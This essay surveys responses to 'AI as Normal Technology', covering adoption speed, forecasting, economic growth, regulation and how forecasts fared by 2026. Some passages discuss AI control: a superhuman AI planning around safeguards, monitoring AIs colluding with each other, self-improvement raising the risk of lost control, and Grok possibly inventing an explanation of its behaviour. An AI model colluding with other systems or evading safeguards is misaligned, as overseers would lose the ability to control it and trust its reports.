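A popular chart showed ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months, far faster than Facebook, Netflix or Spotify. Narayanan and Kapoor call the comparison meaningless because a social network is of little use until one's friends join, Netflix required a subscription, and Spotify was initially invitation-only. They add that ChatGPT apparently took about a year to gain its next 100 million users. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* also cites the two-month record but concludes that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies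 in history.

Narayanan and Kapoor also tried to explain why AI adoption feels so fast. In the 1990s many people used the internet at work or at a friend's house for years before they could afford it at home, and by then they had some idea what to do with it. A new AI feature reaches everyone at once, so people have to keep deciding whether to use it, even if they usually decide not to.

Later surveys measured how deeply people use AI as well as how many use it. For the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), economists asked nearly 14,000 American workers about individual tasks. More than 40 percent of tasks were done with AI by at least a fifth of the workers who performed them, but fewer than 3 percent were done with AI by a majority. The economists call adoption widespread but shallow. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*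 reports that people used AI in 6.3 percent of working hours in mid-2026, up from 4.1 percent in 2024.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore have the stronger argument about how to measure the state of the economy. Alexander still objects that influence shouldn't be judged by hours of use. People spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and a White House aide would need only one session with an AI to get a tariff formula. Average use is a good guide to productivity, but not to what a few powerful users might do.

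### How fast AI can learn

Alexander responds to Kapoor and Narayanan's example of self-driving cars by pointing out that teenagers learn to drive on the same roads in a few months, and that some drive passably after ten or twenty hours. He concludes that the real constraint is data efficiency, meaning how much experience a learner needs to acquire a skill, and he sees no reason why AI should remain worse at this than people.

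Suppose a system needs 10 million hours of driving to become competent, and a company has 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day. Collecting the data would take 1,000 days. A system that learned a hundred times more efficiently would need only ten days, with no change to the roads, the cars or the law. Alexander extends the argument to knowledge of society. ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day, and an efficient enough learner might discover a great deal from them without experimenting on people.

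A reader who has taught motorcycle riding questioned the comparison with teenagers. To turn a motorcycle, riders must move the handlebars in a way that feels wrong, yet learners do this without instruction and often don't believe afterwards that they did. The reader suspected that evolution had already built most of the necessary skill, and that the twenty hours of lessons only complete it. AI might need to learn the equivalent of that inherited skill from data.

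Efficient learning doesn't remove the delay caused by safety testing. American drivers have roughly one death for every hundred million miles, so showing that a new car is as safe as a human driver takes an enormous number of miles. Alexander's objection works against arguments about limits on learning, but testing can still take years where mistakes are rare and deadly.

AI research itself needs fewer such checks, which is why self-improvement matters so much to Alexander. Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted that automated research would increase gradually, with no single moment of takeoff. Alexander agrees that there will be no such moment but doesn't find that reassuring, writing that "the face of Mt. Everest is gradual and continuous" too, and nobody would want to ski down it.

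*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that how steeply AI's abilities grow depends on how long each round of improvement takes. If every round doubles AI's abilities and takes a year, ten rounds take ten years and make AI about a thousand times more capable. If the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, any number of rounds fits into two years, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 2. Such runaway growth requires the length of a round to shrink rapidly towards zero. The paper concludes that runaway growth is harder to reach than recent economic models had suggested, although growth could still be faster than exponential without it.

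Experiments and training runs take time, so the limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe outside the AI companies also apply inside them. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* adds a shortage of data as a possible limit. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that self-improvement is real but won't produce a fast takeoff.

None of this restores their 2025 judgement that the field was nowhere close to self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says AI agents at the company already write entire files of code, and warns that full self-improvement could make losing control more likely. Thompson, who called "AI as Normal Technology" one of the best and wisest pieces he had read about AI, singled out self-improvement as the development that might prove it wrong. He cited Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, who put the chance of reaching that threshold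 by 2028 at 60 percent.

### What counts as human ability

Alexander answers the charge that superintelligence is incoherent by citing a 2017 spoof paper, in which Ben Garfinkel and colleagues used similar reasoning to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human. The reasoning is that size must be meaningless, because a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person by some measures and smaller by others. Yet a jumbo jet is obviously larger than a person. Alexander thinks intelligence works the same way, since Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew even though nobody can say whether he was smarter than Einstein.

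This is a good reply to the claim that nobody can compare intelligence, but it doesn't address Kapoor and Narayanan's other argument, that AI should be compared with people assisted by AI. A year after the original essay, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, repeated much of Alexander's case and answered that argument with the history of "centaur" chess, in which a person and a program play as a team. Garry Kasparov developed the idea after losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. He maintained for years that such teams beat the best programs, but by about 2013 the human partner had become useless.

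The newer essay cites protein structure prediction as evidence that chess, which rewards fast calculation, is not the only task where a human partner adds little to an AI. Human methods had stalled at around 40 percent accuracy before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90 percent, and speed had not been the obstacle. The example adds another such task, but it doesn't show that the same is true of whole occupations, since biologists still decide which proteins to study and what to do with the answers.

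The argument over forecasting is the best test of Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that Alexander "mostly talks past us". They had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained human teams at forecasting, and Alexander asked how anyone could know. In 1980 the best forecasters seemed to be professional pundits. Then the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified "superforecasters" who did better, and later teams and weighted averages improved on individuals. At each stage someone could have mistaken the current best for the limit. Alexander compares this to seeing the fastest human run at 25 miles an hour and concluding that this must be the speed of light. He added that there was no reason for evolution on the African savanna to have perfected human forecasting.

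Narayanan and Kapoor were baffled by Alexander's mention of the savanna, and asked whether he thought they were claiming that a time traveller from there could predict elections. They define human ability as what people can do with their training, data and tools, including AI. On that view, better polls or AI research into forecasting would make humans better forecasters, so a history of improvement through new methods supports their position.

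Suppose that, on a squared-error measure where lower is better, an expert team with simple tools scores 0.21, a new AI scores 0.19, and the same team scores 0.19 when it consults the AI. Alexander would say that AI had overtaken human ability. Narayanan and Kapoor would accept the same scores but disagree, because their broad definition of human ability includes what the team can do with the AI, and so human ability has also risen to 0.19.

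The complaint is fair, but the broad definition makes Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction almost impossible to refute. The stricter original wording gives the team only "simple automated tools", and the AI in the example would beat that team. Alexander's demand for evidence of a ceiling is reasonable against this version. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that forecasting, unlike chess, involves little heavy computation, so trained people with simple tools can get nearly everything out of the data. This is a plausible reason to expect a ceiling, but not a measurement of one. Alexander concedes in a footnote that forecasting might already have reached its limit, and a reader of his reply observed that human records in most fields improve by less and less, as expected near a limit.

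The newer essay also cites more recent data, including a Forecasting Research Institute finding that language models had passed the median member of the public at forecasting and trailed superforecasters by about 20 percent, with parity projected for mid-2027. It cites a 2025 persuasion experiment in which GPT-4, given personal details about its opponents, usually persuaded them more than human debaters did. But the prediction was about getting people to act against their own interests, which is different from changing their opinions in a debate.

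It is also unclear how large a lead would count as "meaningful". In *Narayanan and Kapoor's AI Snake Oil*, an October 2026 review of the pair's earlier book, Collins (2026) objects to their habit of treating weak predictions as useless. Their example is a contest in which 160 teams tried to predict how children's lives would turn out, and the best models explained only 5 to 20 percent of the variation. Collins calculates that a model at the top of that range could still be valuable. A school that used it to choose the tenth of students most in need of help would find close to 30 percent of them, compared with 10 percent by picking at random. A small advantage in forecasting might likewise matter a great deal to a government or an investor.

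### Control against a stronger opponent

Alexander agrees that controls such as monitoring belong in any safety plan, but he expects them to work only while AI is close to human level. In the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, a mediocre control system helps humanity survive long enough to find something better.

Alexander borrows an illustration from James Mickens, a computer scientist who jokingly divided computer security into two cases. If your enemy is an ordinary criminal, a good password will probably protect you. If your enemy is Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, it will replace your phone with a piece of uranium and nothing you do will help. Organizations that face an enemy like Mossad worry about the loyalty of their own people, which Alexander likens to alignment. He compares Kapoor and Narayanan's plan to using a secure web connection, and his own to making sure that Mossad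 doesn't want to kill you.

The analogy assumes that AI will have the money, agents and weapons that make Mossad dangerous, but Kapoor and Narayanan's whole plan is to stop AI from acquiring that kind of power. Spy agencies also use control as well as alignment, since they limit what even loyal employees can see. But Alexander has found a real weakness, because most of the engineering that Kapoor and Narayanan draw on deals with machines that don't plan around their safeguards. In their September 2025 guide, they wrote that control without alignment doesn't "even seem particularly hard", but they did not respond to the analogy.

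They also did not answer Alexander's worry about using one AI system to watch another. He argues that if both are misaligned, they may make a deal with each other, as American and Chinese systems do in the darker ending of *AI 2027*. He accepts that using one system to watch another might work if only some systems are misaligned.

"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that people will supervise AI, but they can't supervise it well unless they know when it is wrong. The forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* discusses an interview in which Narayanan seemed to describe chief executives leaving most or all of their big decisions to AI. An executive who can't judge the AI's advice and loses business by ignoring it has little more than formal control.

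Alexander also rejects the original essay's policy dilemma, in which measures against superintelligence would concentrate power. He says he knows almost no one who wants to ban open models while leaving the big companies alone. Limits on those companies, or a treaty between the United States and China, could reduce both the concentration of power and the risk of misalignment. That works for rules aimed at the largest developers, but it doesn't address what to do when an open model reaches the same abilities some months later.

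The newer essay describes engineered disease as the most concrete danger, because AI would only need to help a person make the pathogen and would never have to escape control. Kapoor and Narayanan had partly answered this by arguing for resilience. Like d/acc, their approach depends on whether society's defences would be ready in time.

### Risks that are uncertain or far away

Two of Alexander's objections don't depend on how powerful AI becomes. Kapoor and Narayanan had separated "speculative" risks from risks such as nuclear war, where the uncertainty lies in how events will unfold. Alexander says nuclear war doesn't fit that description. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 percent, and two groups of skilled forecasters disagreed by a factor of ten about the yearly risk of dying in one. Facts that nobody yet knows,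 such as China's plans for Taiwan, could also resolve much of the uncertainty about nuclear war.

Alexander then argues that the distinction would be dangerous even if it were sound. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two views of the new coronavirus. "Growthers" extrapolated from the rapid spread in Wuhan, while "base-raters" trusted that the world rarely changes so quickly. By the time there was proof that the virus would spread as fast elsewhere, it was too late to prepare. Alexander accepts that many scares come to nothing, as the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet did, but he argues that people who are very uncertain about a danger shouldn't act as though they were certain of safety.

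Alexander admits that Kapoor and Narayanan never explicitly told governments to ignore speculative risks, and that he inferred it. The inference is partly unfair, because they want research to reduce the uncertainty, and they want resilience in case of surprises. But they do say that estimates of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy, and they don't apply the same standard to their own concerns. Alexander points out that no precise model predicts how much AI will erode social trust, yet they want governments to act on that risk. His criticism of the distinction between speculative risks and other risks stands, and their guide does not address it.

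The last objection is about how far ahead to plan. Kapoor and Narayanan declined to look beyond the world they describe, arguing that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could not usefully have planned for electricity. Since they gave no dates, Alexander guessed from the analogy that they might be thinking of 50 to 100 years. He expects transformative AI far sooner but argues that even a distant danger deserves some preparation. People now wish earlier generations had acted sooner on climate change, antibiotic resistance, public debt and the housing shortage.

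In all four cases, people could describe the problem long before it became acute. Kapoor and Narayanan deny that this is true of advanced AI. They replied that detailed scenarios for 2035 or 2045 make sense only to someone who already shares the *AI 2027* outlook, and that the future depends on choices people have yet to make. This explains why they won't write a scenario, but it is a weaker reason for refusing to prepare for one. Much of what they recommend, such as reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers, would also count as preparation on Alexander's view.

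### The tone of the exchange

Alexander called Narayanan and Kapoor "honorable foils" and "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents". He thanked them for debating members of his group in public and listed policies that both sides support. He was much sharper in an appendix called "Random Gripes", where he contrasted the careful institutions he thinks Kapoor and Narayanan hope for with AI companies led by "ketamine-addled maniacs with chainsaws". The political scientist Henry Farrell called the whole reply "grumpy" in Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology*.

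One substantive objection concerns the balance of AI safety research. Kapoor and Narayanan had written that the field focuses heavily on harmful capabilities, and suggested as a compromise that funders spend more on the risks of normal technology. Alexander answered that papers on subjects like bias and fairness already outnumber those on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one. Microsoft alone reported more than 400 people working on responsible AI, while he estimated that all companies together employed about 125 alignment researchers. He extrapolated that estimate from a 2022 count, and the dispute depends partly on whether research into bias counts as AI safety. Still, people who work on catastrophic misalignment would find it strange to compromise by giving more money to a field that, by Alexander's count, is already much larger than theirs.

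Narayanan and Kapoor did not doubt Alexander's good faith, but they said they had read his passage on forecasting several times without working out where he disagreed with them. They declined to answer point by point because they expected to talk past him too. They preferred moderated conversations, where each side could stop and ask what the other meant, and had held eight to ten of them in the past year.

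The later critics were not always harsher. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of "hubris" about control and suggests that their essay is popular because people want it to be true, but says they are probably closer to right than wrong about jobs in 2035 and that their policy advice may be correct. Collins recommends Narayanan and Kapoor to anyone looking for a credible critique of the idea that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence, but finds their arguments on that subject weaker than their criticism of business practice.

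## What did accelerationists and critics of the AI industry make of "AI as normal technology"?

People who expect superintelligence answered Narayanan and Kapoor at length, but accelerationists mostly ignored them. None of the best-known investors, e/acc writers or White House advisers seems to have attacked the essay by name, although someone may have done so in a podcast or social media post that is hard to find. Accelerationists had little reason to attack it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the extinction argument and oppose both licences for powerful models and bans on open ones, so they often agree with accelerationists on policy.

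### Similar arguments from accelerationists

In August 2025 David Sacks, a Silicon Valley investor and President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, posted that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He argued that in a rapid takeoff one model would have left the rest behind, whereas the leading models had similar test scores, kept overtaking one another and were developing different strengths. The economist Tyler Cowen reposted this on his blog, Marginal Revolution, under the title *David Sacks is correct* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that Sacks also thought fears about jobs were overblown and that people were still firmly in charge.

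Narayanan and Kapoor would accept much of that conclusion but not the reasoning. Their thesis doesn't depend on how models compare with one another, so a close contest between companies one summer does little to support it. The close contest is also weak evidence against a takeoff, because nobody would expect one company to get far ahead until the takeoff had begun.

Sacks attacked only the doom-leaning camp. In November 2025, he blamed the public's distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). Two months later, he warned that pessimism could make America lose the AI race, Fortune (2026) reported.

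His colleague Sriram Krishnan, a former venture capitalist, described that race in terms close to Narayanan and Kapoor's. In Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025), he said the aim was for most of the world to use American chips, models and applications, which makes the race a contest over diffusion rather than over who builds superintelligence first. But Krishnan was talking about market share abroad, which a country could win even if its own organizations used AI badly. Narayanan and Kapoor care more about whether organizations learn to use it well.

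Andreessen didn't attack "AI as normal technology" either. In *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (Malice and Andreessen, 2026), he argued that people fear technology because they misunderstand how innovation creates opportunity, and that AI will expand human abilities rather than replace them. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly expect people to move into new kinds of work.

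Agreement on policy did not lead officials to call AI "normal". At the United Nations in September 2026, Trump proposed calling it "super intelligence" and said that whoever wins it "wins". Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, objected that the hype and the panic about rogue machines both rely on broken metaphors, which mislead the public and lawmakers. Narayanan and Kapoor make much the same complaint about utopians and pessimists.

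### A warm reception elsewhere

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in September 2025 that the essay had quickly become the most influential thing either of them had done. They renamed their newsletter after it and began expanding it into a book, planned for 2027. People in charge of AI strategy in various industries told them they had already been thinking along these lines but had doubted themselves because of the hype.

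Within about a month, the New York Times ran three opinion pieces that discussed the essay in depth, including one co-written by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The Economist asked what would follow if AI were just a "normal" technology.

Some of this coverage treated a middle position as one extreme of the debate. The New Yorker contrasted the essay with *AI 2027*, and the Times columnist Ezra Klein used the two to represent different visions of the coming years, as Henry Farrell noted in Programmable Mutter. Other writers then tried to find a middle ground between them. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that their view could pass for scepticism only "in the Silicon Valley bubble". They think their expectations about AI's effect on work are more aggressive than those of most economists who study the subject. They suggested that their essay might already be the middle ground these writers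 wanted.

### How much growth to expect

Optimists have a substantive objection, though few have directed it at the essay. They think AI is spreading faster than any earlier technology and will raise economic growth far above its usual rate. An automated summary of a January 2026 podcast, *Marc Andreessen's 2026 Outlook* (2026), attributes a version of this to Andreessen, who apparently pointed to how quickly AI companies were earning revenue. Revenue is better evidence than a count of people who have tried a chatbot, because customers have to pay, but it doesn't show how much more those customers produce.

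The economist Charles Jones agrees with the optimists that AI will keep improving very rapidly, but not that it will speed up economic growth in the next decade or two. In the summer 2026 issue of the Journal of Economic Perspectives, he calls AI probably the most transformative technology of the modern era. But average income in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870, and electricity, antibiotics, aeroplanes and the internet did not change that long-run rate. A desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner's productivity has not risen in proportion.

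Jones explains this with the idea of weak links, which the journal's managing editor, Timothy Taylor, sets out on his blog, Conversable Economist. The space shuttle Challenger was destroyed in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings leaked in the cold, however well its other parts worked. Similarly, an economy's scarcest inputs limit what its plentiful ones can achieve. Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy. Unlimited free software would help, but people would still need land, energy and physical goods. In one of Jones's illustrations, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which accounts for half of the economy's inputs, and output rises by only 19 percent.

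That is about nine years of ordinary growth at 2 percent. Spread over two decades, it would add almost 0.9 percentage points a year, which would be a welcome gain but would not make the economy unrecognizable.

The result depends heavily on how tight the bottlenecks are. In a standard production formula, making half of all inputs unlimited multiplies output by 2^(σ/(1−σ)), where σ is a number below 1 that measures how easily plentiful inputs can replace scarce ones. With σ at 0.2, the multiplier is 2^0.25, or about 1.19, which matches Jones's figure. With σ at 0.5, output doubles, and as σ approaches 1, the gain grows without limit. An optimist can therefore accept the whole argument about weak links and still expect a boom, if AI turns out to be good at finding ways around scarcity. The record since 1870 is a reason for caution, but no earlier technology could do most cognitive work.

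Cowen, who endorsed Sacks's post, had reached a view similar to Jones's before "AI as Normal Technology" appeared. He is enthusiastic about AI but expects it to transform the economy slowly. *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (Cowen, 2025) relies on "cost disease", the tendency of sectors with slow productivity growth to take up a larger share of the economy over time. Much of the American economy is already run or subsidized by government and slow to change, and Cowen doubts that these sectors will adopt AI quickly or use it well.

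Taylor's remark that the largest gains may be in health gives optimists a better reply. If AI helped researchers give people several more decades of healthy life, the benefit would be enormous even if economic growth barely changed. Jones's calculation would then not weaken Andreessen's argument that delay leads to deaths.

### Use against safety laws

The essay's case against restricting models is convenient for people who oppose AI safety laws for other reasons, including companies that would have to obey them. Kapoor and Narayanan saw such a mixed opposition form in 2024 against SB-1047, the California safety bill. Some opponents were companies protecting their own interests, and others were scholars and advocates of progress. In Kapoor and Narayanan's experience, many of the scholars and advocates objected mainly because they thought the government was exceeding its authority on the basis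 of premises they didn't share.

Even so, clear cases of anyone using the essay to fight a law are hard to find. Many people make similar arguments without it. On the Lawfare podcast, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, complained that states were aggressively regulating a "general purpose technology" that was national and global in scope. The conservative American Enterprise Institute's *As Congress Releases the AI Regulatory Hounds, A Reminder* (2025) argues that rules should be neutral between technologies and that nobody should regulate AI as such. Dean Ball, who commented on a draft of the essay, proposed in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* that federal law should override state laws on AI. But he had been warning about state overregulation since his newsletter began, so he probably did not get this view from the essay.

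A few people have drawn policy conclusions from the word "normal" itself. According to a course page at Aalborg University, if AI is normal, Denmark can rely more on adapting its existing regulations. Thompson wrote that he could understand a plan to treat AI as normal "and let Nvidia export powerful chips to China", though he concluded that AI is not normal.

However, calling AI "normal" does not imply light regulation, because earlier technologies offer plenty of precedents for strict rules. Thompson's own list of what normally happens with a new technology includes monopolies that governments have to deal with, such as Standard Oil and AT&T. It also includes a dangerous early period that ends when regulation catches up, as it did in American meatpacking and coal mining.

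Kapoor and Narayanan call the choice between regulation and diffusion "a false tradeoff". They object to badly designed rules. For example, a law that classes all of insurance or hiring as high-risk may treat software that reads scanned forms the same as software that rejects applicants. Good rules can speed up adoption. After the US aviation regulator set clear requirements for small drones in 2016, the numbers of registered drones and certified pilots rose rapidly.

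Their 2026 reply to Thompson, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?*, gives three reasons to be suspicious of a measure: it acts before any harm has appeared, it burdens people who didn't cause the harm, or it bypasses ordinary lawmaking. The more of these apply, the stronger the justification should be. One example is a Senate bill that followed the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. The first draft would have made it a crime to publish any information about bomb-making on the internet, but the final version covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. The government also tried to restrict encryption, which later made online banking possible.

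They cited the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk as a worrying current example. Their argument is therefore awkward for an administration that wants both rapid AI development and power over the companies doing it.

The essay probably helps opponents of safety laws most by assigning the burden of proof to the other side. In a June 2026 review for Jotwell, where legal scholars recommend one another's work, the law professor Paul Ohm praised the phrase "normal technology" for putting that burden on people who say AI will be unlike anything before it. A legislator who accepts this need only find the extinction argument unproven, not refute it. That is a reasonable default in most disputes, but a dangerous one if the proof would arrive together with the disaster. Ohm read Narayanan and Kapoor as opposing only the more aggressive safety laws, such as SB-1047, and saw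 nothing in their argument against laws on deepfakes, misinformation or lost jobs.

oliviahelens rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis but thinks their policy recommendations may be right, precisely because AI is not normal. She argues that if AI is so powerful, the United States and its allies cannot safely slow down their defences while their adversaries speed up.

### A strange kind of normal

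Some readers accepted the argument but disliked the word "normal." Ethan Zuckerman, in Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025), agreed that AI will take decades to transform most fields. He pointed out that the Mayo Clinic, which uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, employs 55 percent more radiologists than it did when Hinton predicted their decline. But he worried that "normal" suggests that AI behaves in ways people understand.

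Zuckerman's example was Grok. For about a day in May 2025, the chatbot's answers on all sorts of subjects included debunked claims about a "white genocide" of farmers in South Africa. When the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci asked why, it replied that its system prompt, the hidden instructions a company adds to every conversation, required it to accept those claims. Tufekci suspected that an engineer had botched an instruction meant to apply only to questions about South Africa. Zuckerman added that Grok might instead have invented the explanation. In his forty years of programming, surprising results had usually come from programmers' mistakes, because computers followed their instructions exactly.

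Narayanan and Kapoor later said that "normal" doesn't mean predictable, but they were mostly talking about AI's effects on society. That doesn't fully answer Zuckerman's point, which was about the machine itself. The point may not damage their forecast of slow adoption, since a hospital has good reason to be slow in adopting a system whose makers can't explain why it did something. The machine's oddness is a bigger problem for their claim that people can control AI with fairly ordinary engineering.

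*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* objects instead that "normal" is an odd name for a future in which chief executives hand their big decisions to AI.

### Critics of the industry

Some of the industry's critics gladly adopted the phrase, using "normal" to make the industry seem less glamorous. The South African Mail & Guardian's *Never mind the botlickers, 'AI' is just normal technology* (2025) uses it to mock AI's admirers and turn attention to the harm AI does. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *Tech disruptions of the past teach us such change can be harmful* regards AI as an extractive industry that enriches plutocrats, and quotes Narayanan against people who credit AI with magical powers.

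Ohm welcomed this breadth of support but wanted a stronger attack on concentrated power. He thought the pair's 2024 book, *AI Snake Oil*, had been angrier about who controls AI, and that their later essays settled for milder remedies such as research funding and early-warning systems. In his view, the obvious reason AI might do runaway harm is that a small number of investors will profit from it, and governments can address that now. Concern about concentrated power is one of Narayanan and Kapoor's main reasons for opposing restrictions on open models. But more competition between AI companies would do little to stop employers from using AI to watch their staff.

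Audrey Watters, a longtime critic of educational technology, rejected the phrase altogether. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026), a talk she gave on 23 November, she asked how the same two people could get from "snake oil" to "normal" in so short a time. She doesn't think AI has started to work as advertised, so she suspects that people have grown used to being deceived. On this view, calling AI normal helps make the harm acceptable.

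The change is smaller than Watters suggests. As Ohm explains, the "snake oil" in the book was mainly software marketed as able to predict which defendants will reoffend or which applicants will make good employees. Narayanan and Kapoor were already optimistic about chatbots and similar tools. Watters, who conceded that her reading might be ungenerous, also took "normal" to mean mundane, though Narayanan and Kapoor had denied a year earlier that it did.

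Her more serious objection is that placing AI in a line of great inventions implies that technology always moves in one direction, called progress, and that people can only go along with it. She draws on the historian David Noble, who studied the automation of American industry after the Second World War. Noble argued that scientists and engineers present themselves as servants of neutral progress while working towards the goals of the companies and government agencies that pay them. Watters finds the same fatalism in people who predict extinction, because their story leaves all the decisions to technology.

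Narayanan and Kapoor reject technological determinism. They say progress is not automatic and stress that people and institutions can choose between very different futures. But the choices they discuss are mostly about how to adopt AI. They describe slow adoption largely as a set of obstacles, and propose training, open data and better regulation to remove the ones that hold back useful applications. They also write that AI is not going away. Watters is right that their work offers little help to a school that wants to do without AI.

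The main groups of critics disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about these obstacles in different ways. Optimists expect AI to overcome the obstacles quickly, so they find Narayanan and Kapoor too cautious. Alexander finds them too complacent, because he expects a superintelligence to break through both the obstacles and the safeguards. Watters thinks some of the obstacles are worth defending and finds the pair too accepting of AI. These objections are compatible, since AI could spread faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect, be more dangerous than they think, and reach many people who never wanted it.

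Scholars who share Watters's dislike of hype also disagree about whether people are free to refuse AI. Four days before her talk, Lee Vinsel, who studies how people adopt technology, published *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026) in How to Think About Technology. He argued that the spread of generative AI has so far been "totally normal, and boring even". In his account, hype leads a few people to experiment, others watch what works for them, and most wait until a tool is clearly useful and easy to use. People set aside tools that don't help. A teacher can't set aside a chatbot that the school district buys for every classroom, and Vinsel notes that people experience a technology differently when their superiors force it on them. In such cases, he says, the managers are really the ones adopting it.

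## Where did the two forecasts agree, and how have they fared by late 2026?

The *AI 2027* team would mostly accept Vinsel's verdict that AI adoption has been normal so far. In November 2025, three of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, joined Narayanan and Kapoor in publishing *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk. The essay lists eleven points of agreement, some of which are specific enough to check.

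### A search for disagreements

In July 2025 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a two-day workshop where Larsen, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini tried to find near-term questions on which the two sides strongly disagreed. To their surprise, they couldn't find any. Carlini then brought the authors together and wrote a first draft, which the others reworked until they thought it represented their views.

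Agreement is more convincing when people reach it while looking for a dispute than when they set out to negotiate it. But some of the overlap comes from cautious wording. The authors often describe what is "possible" or what would not surprise them, and such forecasts are hard to get wrong.

Five of the eleven points are forecasts. Both sides expect AI to be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. Until then, they expect that people whose tasks AI takes over can probably move to other tasks, and that automating part of AI research will speed up the research as a whole only moderately, because something else will hold it back. Both think strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. They think AI could match human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 and still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably at the end of 2029. They expect strong AGI to arrive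 no earlier than 2029, and AI to matter at least as much as the internet.

The other six mostly concern policy. Both sides consider alignment unsolved and want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They would not let current AI run data centres, nuclear weapons or government decisions by itself. They want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to check them, and governments to hire people who can follow the industry. They welcome the spread of AI through the economy, and they think rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous. They still disagree about whether control can work without alignment.

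### What would count as failure

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that their normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade. They think the view might still help if strong AGI comes about more gradually.

The condition is clearer than anything in Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay, but it leaves room for argument. They think of strong AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment, so they don't expect a company to produce it in a laboratory. If a company had a system in 2031 that beat top experts on every test, but few organizations had found a way to rely on it, Kokotajlo could say that strong AGI had arrived and Narayanan could say it had not.

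The *AI 2027* authors set no matching condition for themselves. They think strong AGI is more likely than not to arrive within the decade. When the scenario was published, the median estimates of Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen were 2028, 2031 and 2031. By the time of the joint essay, they had moved to 2030, 2035 and 2033. If 2035 passes without strong AGI, that will count heavily against them, though Lifland, with a median of 2035, already gave an even chance of a later date.

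### Mathematics

Both sides underestimated AI in mathematics. They had agreed that AI would probably still be unable to "independently discover new science" in early 2029.

Most experts also underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, describes a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one in September 2026, and by October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

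Within ten days in November, AI systems also helped produce a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, and two proofs that separate major classes of algebraic problems, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). Anthropic and then OpenAI released the two algebraic proofs on 23 November, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed them that month in a blog post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. They concern the permanent, a quantity that looks much like the determinant of a matrix. Computing a determinant takes a manageable number of additions and multiplications, but for the permanent that number grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the matrix. Mathematicians had been trying to prove this since the late 1970s.

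Someone could still defend the 2029 forecast by stressing the word "independently", since VentureBeat notes that people still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and work out what the results mean. But a doctoral student whose supervisor suggests the problem and an approach still gets credit for the proof. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, written before the November results, objects to this kind of defence and has little patience with people who keep replacing each test that AI passes with a harder one. He recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that AI solving Millennium problems would be the time to panic.

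A better defence rests on the word "science". A computer can check a mathematical proof without an experiment, so an AI system can try thousands of approaches and quickly find out which ones work. In Narayanan's contrast between chess and medical research, mathematics is closer to chess. VentureBeat also lists a candidate framework for quantum gravity among the month's results, but a physical theory has to be internally consistent and also match observations.

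The results therefore don't refute what Narayanan and Kapoor expect of medicine or law. But they weaken the claim that few important tasks benefit from computation as much as chess does, because many people would have expected research mathematics, a large and demanding human activity, to benefit less.

### Other forecasts and what happened

Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. The table combines his figures with some from the AI Futures Project's own grading of *AI 2027*.

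| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems with known answers) | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
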